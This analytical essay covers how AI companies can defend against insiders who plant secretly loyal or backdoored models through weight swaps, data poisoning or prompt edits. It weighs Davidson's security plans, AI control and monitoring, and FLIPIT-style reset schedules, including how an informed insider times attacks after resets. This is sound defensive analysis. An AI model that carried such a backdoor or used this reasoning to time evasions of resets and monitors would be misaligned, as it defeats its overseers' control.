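A perfect training record does not help if an insider can replace the finished model. Suppose an insider who wants the company to deploy a secretly loyal model has a 50% chance of success by swapping the model and a 20% chance by poisoning the data. If the company halves the chance of successful poisoning, the insider will still swap the model, with a 50% chance of success. If it instead reduces the chance of a successful swap to 10%, the insider will turn to poisoning, with a 20% chance. Better data protection reduces the risk only once a swap is less likely to succeed than poisoning.

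Davidson's plans in Forethought's note on data poisoning follow the same logic. He describes three levels of security a company might have and suggests how to divide additional research effort among them.

| | Prevents swaps | Audits trained models | Tracks all training data | Share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
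| Plan C | No | Yes | No | About 5% |

These percentages are shares of machine-learning research, not of security spending. The research is mainly contests in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find or remove it. Davidson wants to know which defences work at each level of security, and when attacks will become dangerous.

Plan B gets the largest share because a company is most likely to be relying on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, so the research cannot wait. The risk is also higher than under Plan A, so better methods could reduce it more. One research question is whether defenders can remove a backdoor without knowing its password, for example by planting several harmless backdoors and training them away in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. But Davidson expects Plan B to be ultimately insufficient and would use it only until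 a company could adopt Plan A.

He thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, so research on Plan A is worthwhile. It gets less of the budget than Plan B because defenders who track their data already have a strong advantage.

Plan C carries the highest risk of the three and gets only 5%, because better audits cannot prevent a swap. Davidson sees some value in building demonstrations of dangerous secret loyalties, which could pressure companies to improve their security.

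A company that gave swaps 5% of its security budget on this basis would be misreading Davidson, who suspects that leading companies are still at Plan C. They would have to prevent swaps to reach Plan B and track their data to reach Plan A. Under his plans, preventing swaps is therefore the first spending priority and the training record is the second, unless the record takes so long to build that work on both has to start at the same time.

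### Investing in every layer

Banerjee and Aarne call for investing "simultaneously" in secure infrastructure, checks on training data, audits of models, and AI control. AI control means limiting the harm a model can do even if somebody has compromised it. For example, a company can monitor the model's actions in real time, block suspicious ones, give it only narrow tasks or run it in an isolated environment. These measures can help against a prompt edit, a swap or poisoned data, even if nobody knows which one occurred. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of the four defences.

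Several layers of defence are well justified if they fail independently. Four independent defences that each stop half of all attacks would together let through about 6%. But an insider with enough authority could approve a dataset, choose the model's tests and decide which alerts to ignore, so all four defences could fail for the same reason.

Spreading a small budget evenly can also be wasteful. If the money buys four weak defences that each stop 10% of attacks, 66% still get through. A single defence that stopped 60% for the same money would let only 40% through, at least until insiders found a way around it. Banerjee and Aarne do not say how much to spend on each layer or which to complete first. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends several measures for developers but does not rank them either.

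Banerjee and Aarne could reply that all four layers are underdeveloped, so the first money spent on each should achieve more than additional money spent on just one. This argument supports doing the basic work in every layer, but it does not show which expensive project to fund next.

They also propose that the US government pay for some of the work. Intelligence agencies would test companies' infrastructure, security firms would try to poison leading models under controlled conditions, and federal research programmes would develop ways to detect subverted models. A company with a limited budget could reasonably leave more of the general research to these programmes, but only the company can keep its access logs and sign its weights.

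### Resetting the system on a schedule

Regularly replacing the system with a clean version can also reduce the value of an alteration the company has not found. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) analyses this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Either can take control of the system at any time by spending resources, but neither sees when the other does so. Each tries to control the system for as much of the time as possible while spending little.

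Suppose a company resets its system every D days, and an insider who doesn't know the schedule attacks less often than that. An attack is equally likely to come at any point between two resets, so it lasts D/2 days on average. Let k be the cost of an attack, measured in the number of days of control that would make it worthwhile. The insider's average gain from each attack is then

D/2 − k

The attack isn't worthwhile for the insider if D is less than 2k. For instance, if the insider needs 10 days' control to justify an attack, the company can remove the incentive by resetting more often than every 20 days. Attacking more often wouldn't help the insider, because the extra time in control wouldn't be enough to justify the extra attacks.

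An insider who knows the schedule can attack just after each reset and keep control for all D days. The company then has to reset more often than every k days, twice as often as it would against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives an example with 10,000 digital keys that protect company documents. Stealing all the keys costs an attacker $10,000, and the documents are worth $40,000 a year to them. Replacing the keys every six months is enough to deter an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, but deterring one who does takes a replacement every three months. If the company also has some chance of detecting the theft, it can safely wait about eight months, so better monitoring can partly replace frequent resets.

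The company can also reset at random times. In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues study a version of the game in which an insider can warn an outside attacker about resets. They find that a fixed schedule is a poor choice because the attacker can infer it from a few observations. They advise a company that is unsure whether it has such an insider to reset slightly more often than it otherwise would. At an AI company, the staff who carry out the resets would be especially well placed to exploit their timing, so software or a separate team should choose the times.

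In the same model, insiders with little stake in the organisation tend to help the attacker, and those with a larger stake tend to defend it. This is some reason to watch junior staff, but the result depends on the assumption that powerful insiders want the organisation to do well. An executive who wanted an AI model to be loyal to them personally could have a large stake in the company and still attack it.

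Frequent resets make sense only if they are cheap, and the three main kinds of reset for an AI model differ enormously in cost.

| Reset | Time needed | What it can remove | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeploy the prompt | Minutes | A covert edit to the live prompt | An approved prompt without the edit |
| Restore the weights | Probably minutes to hours | A swapped model | Approved weights without a backdoor |
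| Retrain from trusted data | About 56 days for Olmo 3, before release checks | A behaviour planted during training | A dataset without the poison |

If an insider will attack only when they expect more than 20 days of control, the company must reset more often than every 40 days to deter them, or more often than every 20 if they know the schedule. It could easily redeploy the prompt every hour and restore the weights every night. But even a company that did nothing else could not retrain a model the size of Olmo 3 every 40 days. Regular resets can therefore deter prompt edits and swaps, but retraining is far too slow to deter data poisoning.

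If an insider has changed the master copy of a prompt, each reset from that copy puts the change back. The same is true of approved weights that already contain a backdoor and of a poisoned dataset. Van Dijk and colleagues assume that every reset returns control to the defender, which doesn't hold in these cases. If there is a 10% chance that the approved copy contains a backdoor, that chance is still 10% after a hundred resets. A company therefore has to protect and check the copies it resets from before it can rely on resets. For weights, it also has to protect and check the training data.

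The game also measures harm only by how long an attacker is in control, so it leaves out brief edits that do their damage on election day or affect training data before the reset. To limit the risk to training data, a company could restrict the use of new synthetic data until it had confirmed that the model that generated it was running the approved weights and prompt.

A company can also make resets more effective by increasing k. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several servers so that an attacker has to break into all of them. Requiring two people to approve each change has a similar effect. Before each reset, the company should compare the running version with the approved one and save any version that does not match. Otherwise it might remove an alteration, and the evidence of it, without learning that somebody had tampered with the model.

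### What to do now and what to start now

Some useful measures need little new technology. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that no employee have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. The post says major technology companies already do this widely and even small AI laboratories can adopt it. Anthropic later included two-person authorisation and formal procedures for making changes in its stricter ASL-3 security standard.

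Banerjee and Aarne suggest another fairly cheap measure, planting harmful examples that a data filter is known to catch. If the examples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. A company can also log every write to a training dataset long before it has a complete record of its training.

Other projects take longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a world-class internal team to test its safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it finished in October, nearly three months early but more than seven months after setting the goal. A complete training record would probably take even longer, because it affects every team that collects, generates or filters data.

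The table shows the order that follows from different assumptions about insiders and AI.

| Assumption | Cheap measures for now | Long project to start first |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders take the easiest route, and models cannot yet pass on a loyalty | Signed weights and prompts; two approvals for each release | Hardware that checks the running model |
| Models will be able to pass on a loyalty within a few years | The same, plus logs of all dataset changes and of which model wrote each synthetic example | A complete training record, followed by audits that use it |
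| A change lasting a few hours could do very great harm | Two approvals for prompt edits; regular practice in restoring the approved version | Monitoring that can block harmful actions immediately |
| Insiders readily switch routes | Access for each employee to only one route | AI control and monitoring of staff actions across all routes |
| An executive is the most likely attacker | A daily hash of the access logs, sent to an outside body | Independent evaluators who can see executives' access |

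Most of the cheap measures are worth having under several of these assumptions, and a company could introduce them together. The assumptions matter more for projects that need many engineers for a year or more. A company that expects insiders to take the easiest route should finish its protection against swaps before it pays for a complete training record. If it expects models to pass on loyalties soon, it should start the training record without waiting for that protection to be finished.

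Suppose the complete record would take two years to build. A company that started in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, about nine months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If the company thinks OpenAI's target is realistic, it should start on the record now, beginning with the synthetic data and post-training datasets that insiders can most easily alter. If it expects an automated researcher in the late 2030s, it could postpone the expensive parts for several years and keep only the basic logs.
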